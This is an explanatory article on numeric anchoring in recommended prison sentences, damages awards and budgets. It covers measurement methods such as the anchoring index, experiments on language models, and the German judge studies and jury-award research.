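# Numeric anchoring in sentences, damages and budgets recommended by language models

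## What a numeric anchor is and how its pull is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a numeric judgment to shift towards a number presented just before it. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions, but anchors are also common in courts and budget offices. A prosecutor proposes a prison term before the judge sets one, a plaintiff's lawyer requests a sum before the jury deliberates, and a department plans its budget from what it received last year. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. They test whether the sentence, award or allocation a model recommends depends on a number that happens to appear in the prompt, the text the model receives.

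The standard description of the effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which argued that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. They tend to stop adjusting too early, so different starting points lead to different answers. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

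The anchoring effect has held up better than the explanation that people adjust away from the anchor but stop too early. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, point to a replication across 36 samples and settings that found stronger effects on factual questions than the original work had. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized the explanation in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, but four studies with 898 participants could not confirm its prediction that estimates fall closer to the anchor when people have less time to adjust. Researchers can still measure anchoring without the explanation, in language models as well as people, by recording whether the answer moved.

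In the broad sense, an anchor is any number that precedes a numeric judgment and may draw the judgment towards it, whether or not that movement is a mistake. Yoon and colleagues define anchoring as the influence of an *irrelevant* value, which is too narrow for courts because a prosecutor's demand is relevant. Movement towards the anchor is called assimilation, and movement away from it is called contrast.

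### Two ways to present the number

In the wheel-of-fortune study, people first answered a comparative question, whether the quantity was higher or lower than a given number, and then gave their own estimate. In another example that Yoon and colleagues retell, people who were first asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, while those asked about 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The comparative question makes everybody treat the number as a candidate answer. This is also its weakness, because the experimenter prompts them to compare an arbitrary number with the quantity they are about to judge, and few people have to do that in ordinary life.

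Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, removed that step and tested exposure alone. In one study, students copied an identification number between 1928 and 1935 from a note on their questionnaire, did a small task with it, and then estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Students who only checked the colour of the ink gave slightly higher estimates than a group without a number (effect size r = 0.16). The effect was larger for those who checked whether the number was greater than 1920 or 1940 (0.29), and largest for those who compared it directly with the number of physicians (0.48). Of the participants with a number, 79% reported that it had no effect on them, yet the same people gave a mean estimate of 322 physicians, against 221 in the control group. In a further study, copying 35 numbers raised later estimates, but copying seven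 did not. Exposure alone can therefore affect people's estimates, but it takes attention, so a null result for a number mentioned in passing is weak evidence about a number that lawyers argue over at length.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) applies both designs to language models. The comparative version takes two turns. The model first receives a question such as how many fjords Norway has, with the addition "Is it higher or lower than 2500?", and must reply with one word. It then receives the question without that addition. The exposure version takes one turn, in which a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" precedes a question about the weight of a pelican. In the comparative version, the model's own "Higher" or "Lower" is still in the conversation when it gives its estimate, so part of the pull could come from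 keeping the second answer consistent with the first, a complication with no close counterpart in the exposure version.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes the nearest test for budgets, as part of a battery of 30 biases. In a typical item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The control prompt contains no other number. The other prompt adds the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Software drew the 87 at random, but nothing in the prompt indicates this, so a reader could reasonably take it for somebody's proposal.

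### Where the number comes from

The ambiguity of that 87% recurs throughout the subject, because a number's value as evidence depends on its source. A figure of 36 months is an irrelevant anchor if it comes from a pair of dice, since the roll carries no information about the right answer. The same 36 months is an informative anchor if it comes from a sentencing guideline, which reflects some knowledge of the right answer. It is a partisan anchor if it comes from a prosecutor, who may know the case well but wants a particular result.

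| Number | Source | Kind | What it can reveal about the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | Dice, a wheel, a file number | Irrelevant | Nothing |
| Party demand (in civil cases also the ad damnum) | Prosecutor, defence or plaintiff | Partisan | Something about the case, bent towards one side's interest |
| Earlier award or sentence | A court in a comparable case | Informative | How others valued similar facts |
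| Guideline range | A sentencing commission or similar body | Informative | The usual punishment for this class of offence |
| Statutory cap | The legislature | Informative about the law, often not about the case | The most that the law allows |
| Last year's allocation | The previous budget round | Informative | What earlier decision-makers accepted, mistakes included |

Which of these labels fits a number depends on the case. A $500,000 cap on damages matters a great deal for a claim worth $700,000 but is close to a random number for a claim worth $40,000. An earlier award in a case with quite different injuries is not much more relevant than a random number.

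The source of an anchor can affect how strongly it influences people. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment by Glöckner and Englich in which sentencing figures from judges and prosecutors influenced people more than a layperson's figure from an unrelated criminal case. But participants may find a number informative even when the experimenter considers it irrelevant. In two experiments that used digits of people's own Social Security numbers as anchors, 34% and 15% of participants said they considered the digits informative. A researcher who wants an irrelevant anchor therefore has to make it clear that the number is random, as in the experiment in which lawyers rolled dice before choosing a sentence.

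Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, turned this into a measurement for models. Each factual question appears with the same numbers, described either as output from an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a "reliable reference source". Source selectivity is the pull under the reliable description minus the pull under the random one. A value near zero means that the model's answers moved about as far under both descriptions, or did not move under either.

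### The anchoring index

The simplest measure of an anchor's pull is the raw difference between estimates under a low and a high anchor, or between estimates with and without an anchor. Lee and Morewedge (2021) define the anchoring effect this way in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*. This measure doesn't account for the distance between the anchors. A difference of nine months shows a stronger pull if the two anchors were one year apart than if they were twenty years apart, but the raw difference is the same in both cases.

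In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, put the measurement on a common scale. A calibration group first answers without any anchor. The researchers then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for everybody else, so that both numbers are off-centre without being absurd. The anchoring index that Huang and colleagues take from this work is

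$$AI = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

where $A$ stands for the anchors and $M$ for the median answers under them. An index of 0 means no pull and 1 means that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. A negative value means contrast. Huang and colleagues put the usual result in human tests at about 0.4 to 0.6.

Take an invented burglary case. A researcher runs it 200 times with a prosecutor's demand of 12 months in the prompt and 200 times with a demand of 36 months, and changes nothing else. The median recommendation is 18 months under the low demand and 27 under the high one:

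$$AI = \frac{27 - 18}{36 - 12} = \frac{9}{24} = 0.375$$

Suppose another 200 runs with no demand give a median of 20 months. We can then calculate a separate index for each demand. The high demand moved the answer by 7 of a possible 16 months (0.44), and the low demand moved it by 2 of a possible 8 (0.25). A high demand therefore helps the prosecutor more than a low demand helps the defendant, a difference that the single index of 0.375 does not show.

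Some versions of the index also hide the direction of the shift. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index because models sometimes moved away from the anchor on a few questions. This counts movement away from the anchor as pull toward it. The sign is worth keeping for sentencing, because without it chance differences average above zero even for a model with no anchoring.

Sums of money need a further step, because they spread over several orders of magnitude. Across eleven preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, Lee and Morewedge found that raw anchoring effects grow with the size of the thing judged, from doughnuts to hotel rooms. Wilson and colleagues had a related problem, with skewed answers and very unequal variances, and analysed logarithms instead. Jhang does the same to the index itself:

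$$AI_{\log} = \frac{\ln M_{\text{high}} - \ln M_{\text{low}}}{\ln A_{\text{high}} - \ln A_{\text{low}}}$$

Jhang computes the index question by question from the individual estimates, but $M$ can also be a median over many runs. Taking logarithms hardly changes the result in the burglary case, where $\ln 1.5 / \ln 3$ is 0.37. It matters more when the anchors are far apart. Suppose a plaintiff demands $100,000 in one version of an invented injury case and $10 million in the other, and the median awards are $200,000 and $800,000. The plain index is 600,000 / 9,900,000, or 0.06, which makes the effect look negligible. The logarithmic index is $\ln 4 / \ln 100$, or 0.30, which means that every tenfold increase in the demand doubles the award. Because zero has no logarithm, awards of nothing and sentences without prison drop out of this formula and need to be counted separately.

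Both forms of the index depend on the choice of anchors. Yoon and colleagues report that anchoring on prices is stronger when the anchors lie within the range people find plausible. An absurdly high anchor also enlarges the index's denominator. Two indices are comparable only if their anchors were similarly placed relative to the unanchored answers.

### When the subject is a model

A judge who has already sentenced a burglar remembers the case, so researchers studying people compare groups and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar. A language model retains nothing between separate conversations unless it has a memory feature, so a researcher can run one case hundreds of times, change a single number and attribute any systematic difference to that number. Huang and colleagues ran each comparative question 100 times per anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*,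 Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) also kept the prompt's length and layout the same by replacing the number with a string of X's that takes up the same length in the model's input.

Running the same prompt repeatedly produces a distribution of answers, because most systems draw each next word at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely candidates are chosen. A thousand runs of one burglary case therefore describe only how one model responds to that case, however small the p-value, and a claim about sentencing needs many different cases. Cohen's d, the standardised effect size common in psychology, divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. A low temperature narrows that spread and can inflate d even when the medians don't change. The anchoring index avoids this problem because it divides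 by the gap between the anchors. The percentile method for choosing anchors can fail when answers vary too little. If a model recommends 24 months in 190 of 200 unanchored runs, its 15th and 85th percentiles are both 24, so the low and high anchors would be identical.

With open models, researchers can use the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, took the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and used the weighted average of the answers as the model's estimate. This method reveals small shifts that a few dozen sampled answers would miss. He kept the question about African countries only as a control and left it out of the rankings, because the models' training text may have included that famous experiment.

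The response format also affects the measured pull. Owusu and colleagues offer nine fixed options and average over 20 random orderings, since models can favour a letter or a position in the list. Jhang compared a request for one number with a request for five weighted estimates. The index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger one. Jhang reports these figures as descriptive and did not test them as hypotheses, so their exact sizes deserve little weight. They are still reason enough to attribute an index to the combination of model, settings and request wording.

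### A check that needs no correct answer

The Mississippi has a length. A burglary has no correct sentence that a researcher could look up, and the same goes for the price of a lost leg. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a way to find errors in such cases, with legal judgments as one of their examples. Their rule is that if several inputs stand in some relation $P$, then the correct answers to them, whatever they are, must stand in some relation $Q$. A model $f$ is consistent if

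$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

The simplest rule, invariance, is that inputs with no relevant differences should get the same answer. If the 12 and the 36 in the burglary case had come from a random-number generator, the two prompts would describe the same crime, and the correct sentence, if there is one, would be the same for both. The model recommended 18 months for one and 27 months for the other. Because these are nine months apart, at least one would be wrong by four and a half months or more, whatever the correct sentence is.

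Testing for anchoring requires comparing two sets of runs rather than two single runs, because a model that samples its words can give conflicting answers to the same prompt. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging over several outputs reduces this problem. One clear violation proves a fault, but passing the check does not show that the recommendations are sound, since a model that recommends 24 months for every crime from shoplifting to murder would pass.

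The law gives judges a range of sentences, and 18 and 27 months may both lie inside it, in which case neither recommendation is an error. Even without a single correct sentence, the shift is unfair, because two defendants with the same file would serve terms nine months apart on account of a random number. The shift is a problem only if the number was uninformative. A guideline, an earlier award or even a party's demand may properly move the recommendation, by an amount that depends on how much its source knew.

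## Experiments with judges and lawyers who set prison sentences

Much of the experimental evidence on anchors and prison sentences comes from three psychologists in Germany, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. In papers published between 2001 and 2006, they gave judges, prosecutors and junior lawyers a written criminal case with a suggested sentence, and asked what sentence they would pass. The suggestion came from a prosecutor in some studies, and from a computer science student, a journalist or a pair of dice in others. Suggestions from all of these sources affected the sentences participants chose, including the dice, which should have had no effect if lawyers treated a suggested sentence purely as evidence.

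The researchers mainly used two case files, one about shoplifting and one about rape. They prepared the files with legal experts and included witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant passages of the German penal code. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews this work and reports that experienced judges found the files realistic and complete but disagreed widely about the same file. Their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in the shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case. This much discretion left plenty of room for a suggested number to affect the sentence.

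### Demands from a prosecutor and from a student

*Sentencing under Uncertainty* (Englich and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three studies. In the first, criminal trial judges moved their sentences towards the prosecutor's demand. According to InThinking, a teaching site, the sample was only 19 young judges, with an average of just over nine months' experience. The demand had the same influence in the second study regardless of how relevant it seemed, and in the third regardless of the judges' experience.

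*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment with judges who had worked for more than 15 years on average. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in the rape case. Judges who considered the higher demand passed sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered the lower one. Dividing 8 months by the 22 months between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36, calculated from means rather than the usual medians. The demands influenced law students without courtroom experience to a similar degree.

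A first-year computer science student knows little about sentencing, but a judge could still suspect that the researchers had picked a plausible figure for the student to present. People often take a number in a question as a hint. Someone who asks whether a used car is worth more than €5,000 implies that it is worth about that much. Psychologists call this explanation of anchoring conversational inference. To rule it out, researchers need to use a number that participants believe nobody chose.

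### A journalist, a random number and loaded dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) contains four studies. In the first, a journalist asked one group whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and asked the other group the same question about three years. A reporter's question should not influence a judge's sentence, but the group that heard the higher number gave longer sentences. However, a journalist's figure might reflect public opinion or something said in court.

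The participants in the second study were practising judges and prosecutors, recruited at an educational conference, with an average of 13 years' experience. They read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random and reflected no judicial expertise. Each participant rated the demand as too low, too high or just right and then chose a sentence. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* reports average sentences of about 4 months after the low demand and 6 months after the high one, a difference equal to a third of the gap between the demands.

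Some participants may not have believed the instructions, so in the third study junior lawyers produced the number themselves. They threw a pair of dice and wrote the total into their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give 3 for one group and 9 for the other. The mean sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9:

$$AI = \frac{7.81 - 5.28}{9 - 3} = \frac{2.53}{6} \approx 0.42$$

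The lawyers in the second group gave the same woman a sentence about eleven weeks longer than the first group did for the same thefts. Researchers have since given this case to language models, so the difference between the lawyers' sentences also serves as a benchmark for the models.

A few participants may have misunderstood the task and taken the dice seriously, but that would explain only about half of the effect if the lawyers' own reports are accurate. Asked afterwards, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision and 21% said it was relevant. Englich suggests that some of the 21% were reporting an influence they had noticed but didn't think legitimate. Even if all of the 21% had copied the dice exactly and everybody else had ignored them, the two groups would have differed by only 0.21 × 6, or about 1.3 months. The observed difference was twice that, so the rest must come from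 lawyers who said the number didn't matter.

### Why a throw of dice might change a sentence

Mussweiler and Strack explain anchoring with a theory called selective accessibility. A judge who is asked whether a rape case deserves more or less than five years first considers whether five years could be right, and looks for facts that would fit it, such as the defendant's use of force. When the judge then chooses a sentence, these facts come to mind more easily than the mitigating ones, so the case seems more serious than it would have after a question about one year. On this account, an anchor can have this effect even when its source has no authority.

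The fourth study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested this directly. After the dice and the comparative question, but before choosing a sentence, participants sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory arguments about the shoplifting. Those with the high number recognised incriminating arguments faster than those with the low number. The theory predicts this, because people should be quicker to recognise arguments they have just thought about. It also predicts faster recognition of exculpatory arguments after a low number, but Englich describes the result only for incriminating arguments.

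A simpler theory, numeric priming, holds that a number stays in a person's mind and influences the next estimate, whatever the number refers to. Mussweiler and colleagues offer two findings against it. A question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its width less than estimates of its height, although the number was the same. In one experiment, anchoring effects lasted a week, during which the participants must have seen hundreds of other numbers. Both findings suggest that the content of the comparison matters as well as the number.

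Later studies have weakened the evidence for selective accessibility. In 2019 Harris and colleagues reported failed attempts to replicate one of its key results. Englich's review also relied on experiments in which numbers shown too briefly to notice shifted people's later estimates, but two close, preregistered replications of that effect failed in 2021. Röseler and colleagues, who cite both papers, found no anchoring in two of their own four studies. Participants in those two studies answered on a visual scale or by choosing between two options, so anchoring may depend more on the classic question format than the early literature assumed.

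Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that most of the German studies made participants judge whether the suggested sentence was too high or too low before choosing their own. They cite Grau and Bohner (2014) for the rival explanation that people may simply stay consistent with their answer to that question.

It is not obvious that consistency alone could produce anchoring, but a small invented example shows that it can. Imagine lawyers with no opinion on the shoplifting case, who regard every sentence from 0 to 12 months as equally good. Asked about nine months, they answer at random. Half say that nine is too low and then choose something between 9 and 12, on average 10.5. The other half say that it is too high and choose something between 0 and 9, on average 4.5. The group's mean is 7.5 months. Asked about three months, half end up between 3 and 12 (on average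 7.5) and half between 0 and 3 (on average 1.5), so the mean is 4.5. The index is

$$AI = \frac{7.5 - 4.5}{9 - 3} = 0.5$$

This is slightly more than the dice study found, even though nobody in the example has thought about the facts of the case. Real lawyers do have opinions, and one who firmly believes in six months will call nine too high and three too low, and will choose six both times. The consistency account therefore predicts that the effect comes from people who give the less expected first answer, by calling nine months too low or three months too high. In the example, people who give the more expected answer show the opposite effect, averaging 4.5 months after a nine and 7.5 after a three. Researchers can test this prediction by sorting participants by their first answer.

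Some direct evidence also suggests that the comparative question matters. In a 2005 experiment by Englich, trainee lawyers read that a spectator had shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Their sentences moved towards the heckler's demand, but according to Imhoff and Nickolaus the effect could disappear when participants did not first have to evaluate that demand. Real judges don't have to say whether a heckler's number is too high. If the effect depends mostly on being asked that question, the dice study is better evidence of how people answer pairs of questions than of how stray numbers affect sentences in court.

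### Two demands in sequence

Judges in real trials hear at least two sentencing recommendations. In German trials the prosecution proposes a sentence first and the defence replies. This order is meant to favour the defendant by giving the defence the last word. *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) tested whether the defence's reply offsets the prosecution's demand. In the first part, defence lawyers read the rape case with a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months and then recommended a sentence themselves. Their recommendations ranged from acquittal to 30 months, and they recommended longer sentences for their own client when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months.

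A defence lawyer might adapt to the prosecutor's demand on purpose, because a request for acquittal could sound absurd next to a demand for nearly three years. When the researchers asked about strategy, none of the lawyers reported doing this. They mentioned countering the prosecution's case, asking for the lowest possible sentence, aiming for probation or demanding an acquittal. Englich takes this to show that the drift was unintended. The inference is a little awkward, because Englich argues in the same review that people can't observe what has influenced their judgment. The answers are good evidence that the lawyers didn't plan to adapt, but weaker evidence about how they arrived at a figure.

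In the second part, experienced judges and prosecutors took the role of trial judge. Each saw the prosecutor's demand and the sentence that a defence lawyer had actually recommended in reply to it. Sentences again moved towards the prosecutor's number, partly because a higher demand raised the defence's recommendation, which then raised the sentence. Participants with experience in criminal law were influenced about as much as the others. They were more confident in their decisions, but confidence did not correlate with how strongly the demand influenced them.

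If the first number influences sentences this much, defendants should benefit when the defence speaks first. Englich describes unpublished work with Rost in which they did. In the shoplifting case, the defence always demanded one month and the prosecutor demanded either three or nine. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentences when it came first but not when it came second. In a related experiment, the defence presented either its three strongest or its three weakest arguments. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentence, but the quality of the defence's arguments did not, even though participants could tell which arguments were strong.

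Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the effect of order in a larger study of 475 advanced law students and registered their predictions in advance. The students read a file on a manslaughter case in which a man had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and struck that man over the head with a bottle. The file contained police and medical reports, witness statements, the defendant's record and both closing speeches. German law allows a very wide range of sentences for this offence, so the researchers could vary the demands widely without making them implausible. They did not ask the students a comparative question.

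The design had three combinations of demands, each presented in both orders. The prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months and the defence for 75 or 27. Because the prosecution always asked for more, sentences should be higher when it speaks first if the first demand has more influence, and lower if the last demand does. If both count equally, the order should make no difference and the sentence should follow the average of the two demands.

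| Prosecution and defence demands (months) | Average of the two | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 and 75 | 90 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 and 75 | 114 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 and 27 | 90 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The results fit the third prediction. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37. Averaged over the three combinations, sentences differed by about 0.2 months between the two orders. The margin of error, estimated from the published means and spreads, is roughly four and a half months either way, so the test could have missed a small advantage for the first speaker but not a large one. The students could look back at the first demand at any time, which may have weakened any effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this choice by arguing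 that German judges take notes and have both numbers in front of them when they decide.

The students also disagreed more when the demands were further apart. With the prosecution speaking first, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 months when the demands were 30 months apart and 31 months when they were 126 months apart, although the average demand was the same. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than all starting from the midpoint. But the same spread could arise if every student considered both demands but weighted them differently. Under either explanation, an extreme demand makes a sentence harder to predict, even when an extreme counter-demand keeps the average unchanged.

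The result is more encouraging for the defence than the earlier work. A low request lowered the sentence about as effectively as a high demand raised it, even when the low request came second. This does not contradict the finding that defence lawyers' requests move towards the prosecutor's demand, because the researchers set the defence's figure themselves. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that well-prepared professionals would be swayed so easily, but they did not test this.

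### Random numbers that fail to anchor

The students in the manslaughter study had good reason to consider the two demands, because both came from lawyers who knew the file. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that a sensible judge might use the demands as evidence, so their result can't show whether an irrelevant number affects a sentence. The closest experiments on that question outside the law measure how much people would pay for ordinary goods.

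Yoon and colleagues review experiments on whether arbitrary numbers affect how much people will pay. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy items such as wine or a cordless mouse at a price taken from the last two digits of their Social Security number. Students with higher digits were then willing to pay more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment in 2012 with 78 undergraduates, who drew their number from a computer, and found no significant anchoring for any of the six items. Drawing a random number from a computer is very similar to throwing dice, so this result casts some doubt on the dice study. Other researchers found weak or no anchoring when real customers paid real money.

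One explanation is that people could see that the computer's numbers were random, whereas a Social Security number feels meaningful. Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz found support for this in 2013, when digits from the serial number of a receipt in people's wallets affected general-knowledge answers less than numbers embedded in the question did. But Yoon and colleagues compared Social Security digits with computer-drawn numbers in their own experiments, with 392 participants overall. They found strong anchoring, and the difference in procedure did not explain the conflicting results. They also looked for signs that journals had published only the successful studies of this kind, and found none.

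Legal experiments also conflict on whether an anchor's relevance matters. The 2001 paper concluded that the relevance of a sentencing demand makes no difference. Englich's 2015 experiment with Glöckner suggests that it does. According to Imhoff and Nickolaus, the irrelevant anchors in that experiment had no effect at all, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which numbers rolled on dice influenced sentences.

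The harshest statistical criticism concerns incidental anchoring, where people merely see a number in passing. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues on his blog, Replication Index, that publication bias has distorted this literature and that unbiased replications put the effect at or near zero. He also claims that there is no empirical support for irrelevant numbers biasing judgments. That goes too far for the dice study, where participants wrote the number down and had to evaluate it, and for the classic experiments with a comparative question, which have replicated well. Still, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the dice study with practising lawyers in the twenty years since it appeared, even though it is widely cited.

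### What small samples of lawyers can show

Judges are hard to recruit, so the early studies used few of them. If researchers split 19 judges into groups of ten and nine, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about one standard deviation of the sentences, and only a difference at least that large would be statistically significant. If the true effect were half as large, the study would usually miss it, and any statistically significant estimate would be at least twice the true effect. With about 79 students in each group, Imhoff and Nickolaus had a margin of about a third of a standard deviation.

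Several small studies that agree are more convincing than one, provided that studies that found no effect were published too. Some may not have been. Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of legal anchoring experiments, which found a clear overall effect but also some evidence of publication bias. The indices of 0.36 and 0.42 are therefore better read as signs of a substantial effect in these experiments than as precise measurements.

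The claim that expertise offers no protection against anchoring is weaker still. The studies show that experienced judges can be anchored, but not that experience makes no difference. They found no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced participants, but small studies often miss real differences. If experience reduced the effect by a third, a comparison of a few dozen people would probably not detect it.

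Testing more judges would not solve every problem either, because nearly all of the evidence comes from a handful of German case files. Even a thousand judges reading the shoplifting case would only show precisely how judges sentence one repeat shoplifter. German law also allows wide sentencing ranges for these offences, which leaves more room for an anchor to shift the sentence than a strict guideline would. The participants also knew that nobody would go to prison. Imhoff and Nickolaus expect people to read a hypothetical case less carefully, which probably strengthens the influence of a readily available number. On the other hand, a real prosecutor's demand comes from a colleague whom the judge may have trusted for years, and a dice roll doesn't reproduce that trust.

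## Experiments with jurors and judges who set damages

Jurors who award money for pain and suffering often have no statutory limits to work within, as judges do when sentencing a shoplifter, and no market price to consult. Hans, Reed and colleagues note in *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* that American juries hear only general advice to award a fair and reasonable sum. Jurors can add up medical bills and lost wages, but the only figure they hear for the pain itself may be the one the plaintiff's lawyer requests.

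More serious injuries usually bring higher awards, but people agree more about how badly someone was hurt than about how much money the injury deserves. *From Meaning to Money* (Hans, Helm and Reyna, 2018) gives an example. In one study, 35 community members read a personal injury case without any suggested figure and awarded an average of $61,992. In another study, students who read the same case awarded $224,288, more than three times as much.

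### How much a plaintiff can ask for

The best-known experiment on damages requests is Chapman and Bornstein's *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996). According to Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), ordinary adults read about a personal injury and chose an award after the plaintiff had asked for $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion. Awards rose with the request, even though $1 billion is an absurd amount for one person's injury.

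The Decision Lab describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which a plaintiff claimed that a birth control pill had caused her ovarian cancer and sued the health organisation that prescribed it. Mock jurors who heard a demand for $5 million were 43.9% confident that the organisation had caused her illness, compared with 26.4% for those who heard a demand for $20,000. The demand apparently changed what jurors believed about the facts as well as the damages they awarded. The experiment had only 56 participants, so this result needs support from larger studies.

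A very large request can also backfire. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, Marti and Wissler found that mock jurors awarded more after a request for $15 million than after one for $25 million, which they considered excessive. Awards were lowest after a request for $1.5 million. In both experiments, plaintiffs did no worse with an excessive request than with a modest one.

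Jurors in these studies heard from only one side. *Anchors Away* (Magnus, 2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, draws on an experiment by Campbell and colleagues (2016) that included both sides. Mock jurors followed a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff demanded either $250,000 or $5 million. The defence ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or argued that any award should be only $50,000. Participants decided both liability and damages, and the researchers combined the answers of randomly chosen groups of twelve into simulated juries.

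The higher demand raised awards considerably and made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, but the drop in liability findings was too small to cancel the gain from larger awards. As a hypothetical example, suppose plaintiffs who make the low demand win half their cases and receive $200,000 on average when they win. A claim then has an expected value of $100,000 before trial. If the high demand cut the success rate to 45% but raised the average award to $800,000, the expected value would be $360,000.

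Defence lawyers often avoid naming a figure because they fear that jurors will hear it as an admission of fault. In this experiment, the $50,000 counter-offer did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable. But none of the three responses did much against the $5 million demand, and the choice among them mattered only when the plaintiff asked for $250,000. Magnus reports a stronger effect, with the counter-offer reducing awards by 43% compared with silence and by 76% compared with an attack alone. Cuts that large are hard to reconcile with the result for the $5 million demand, so they may describe the $250,000 one. If both percentages are right, jurors awarded more than twice as much after an attack as after silence, perhaps because a lawyer who attacks a number also repeats it. Two older studies on Magnus's list reached different conclusions about whether a defence figure lowers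 awards at all.

### The same sum by the hour

A plaintiff's lawyer can also present a large sum as a rate, such as a dollar amount for each day of suffering. American jurisdictions differ on whether they allow this, and courts that forbid it worry that it exploits jurors' irrationality. In an online experiment, 732 participants watched a video of a trial. Large lump-sum demands raised awards, as in earlier work, but daily rates that added up to similar amounts did not. The daily rates did make jurors more likely to find for the plaintiff, which raised the expected value of the case, possibly because a rate lets the lawyer explain where a large total comes from. If so, the daily rate works as an argument rather than an anchor, and courts have less reason to forbid it.

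An earlier experiment by McAuliff and Bornstein (2010), with 180 participants, gave a different result. The plaintiff either made no request or asked for about $175,000 for two years of pain, expressed as a lump sum, $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month. The lump sum and the hourly rate produced larger awards than the monthly rate or no request. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that people compare the rates with wages, so $10 an hour seems modest and $7,300 a month seems like a lot.

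This is hard to reconcile with the numeric priming theory, because the smallest number in the experiment was among those that raised awards most. The two experiments also differed in what jurors had to decide, which may account for part of the difference in their results. McAuliff and Bornstein told participants that the defendant was liable, so anyone persuaded by the hourly rate could show it only in the award. Participants in the video experiment could show it in the verdict instead.

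### From severity to a sum of money

The psychologists Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna have proposed a theory of how jurors set damages, based on fuzzy-trace theory. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store both the exact wording or number and the general meaning, or gist, and rely mainly on the gist when they make judgments. In Hans and Reyna's account, a juror first decides whether the plaintiff deserves any money, then judges whether the injury is minor or severe and whether the award should be low, medium or high, and finally looks for a number that fits. The number may draw on everyday life, where one dollar is little and a million is a lot, or on figures from the trial, including medical bills and the lawyers' demands.

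On this theory, a low medical bill can hurt a plaintiff's case. Shaw and Larson (2026), in *Requesting Less, Winning More*, describe plaintiffs' lawyers who withdraw a small claim for medical costs. The judge then excludes the bills, so jurors never hear the low figure. Large awards often follow, but lawyers presumably use this tactic in cases where they expect it to work, so the awards alone don't show that it does.

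If jurors look for a fitting number, a figure that helps them judge how much money is a lot should influence them more than one that does not. Hans and colleagues tested this with 154 students, who read a case in which the court had already settled liability and economic losses. One group saw no anchor. The others first answered whether the award for pain and suffering should be above or below one of two figures, $50,000 or $1.5 million. The researchers described the figures either as the median income for a year and a lifetime, respectively, or as the cost of renovating the courtroom. Students rated the renovation cost as much less meaningful for the award than either income figure.

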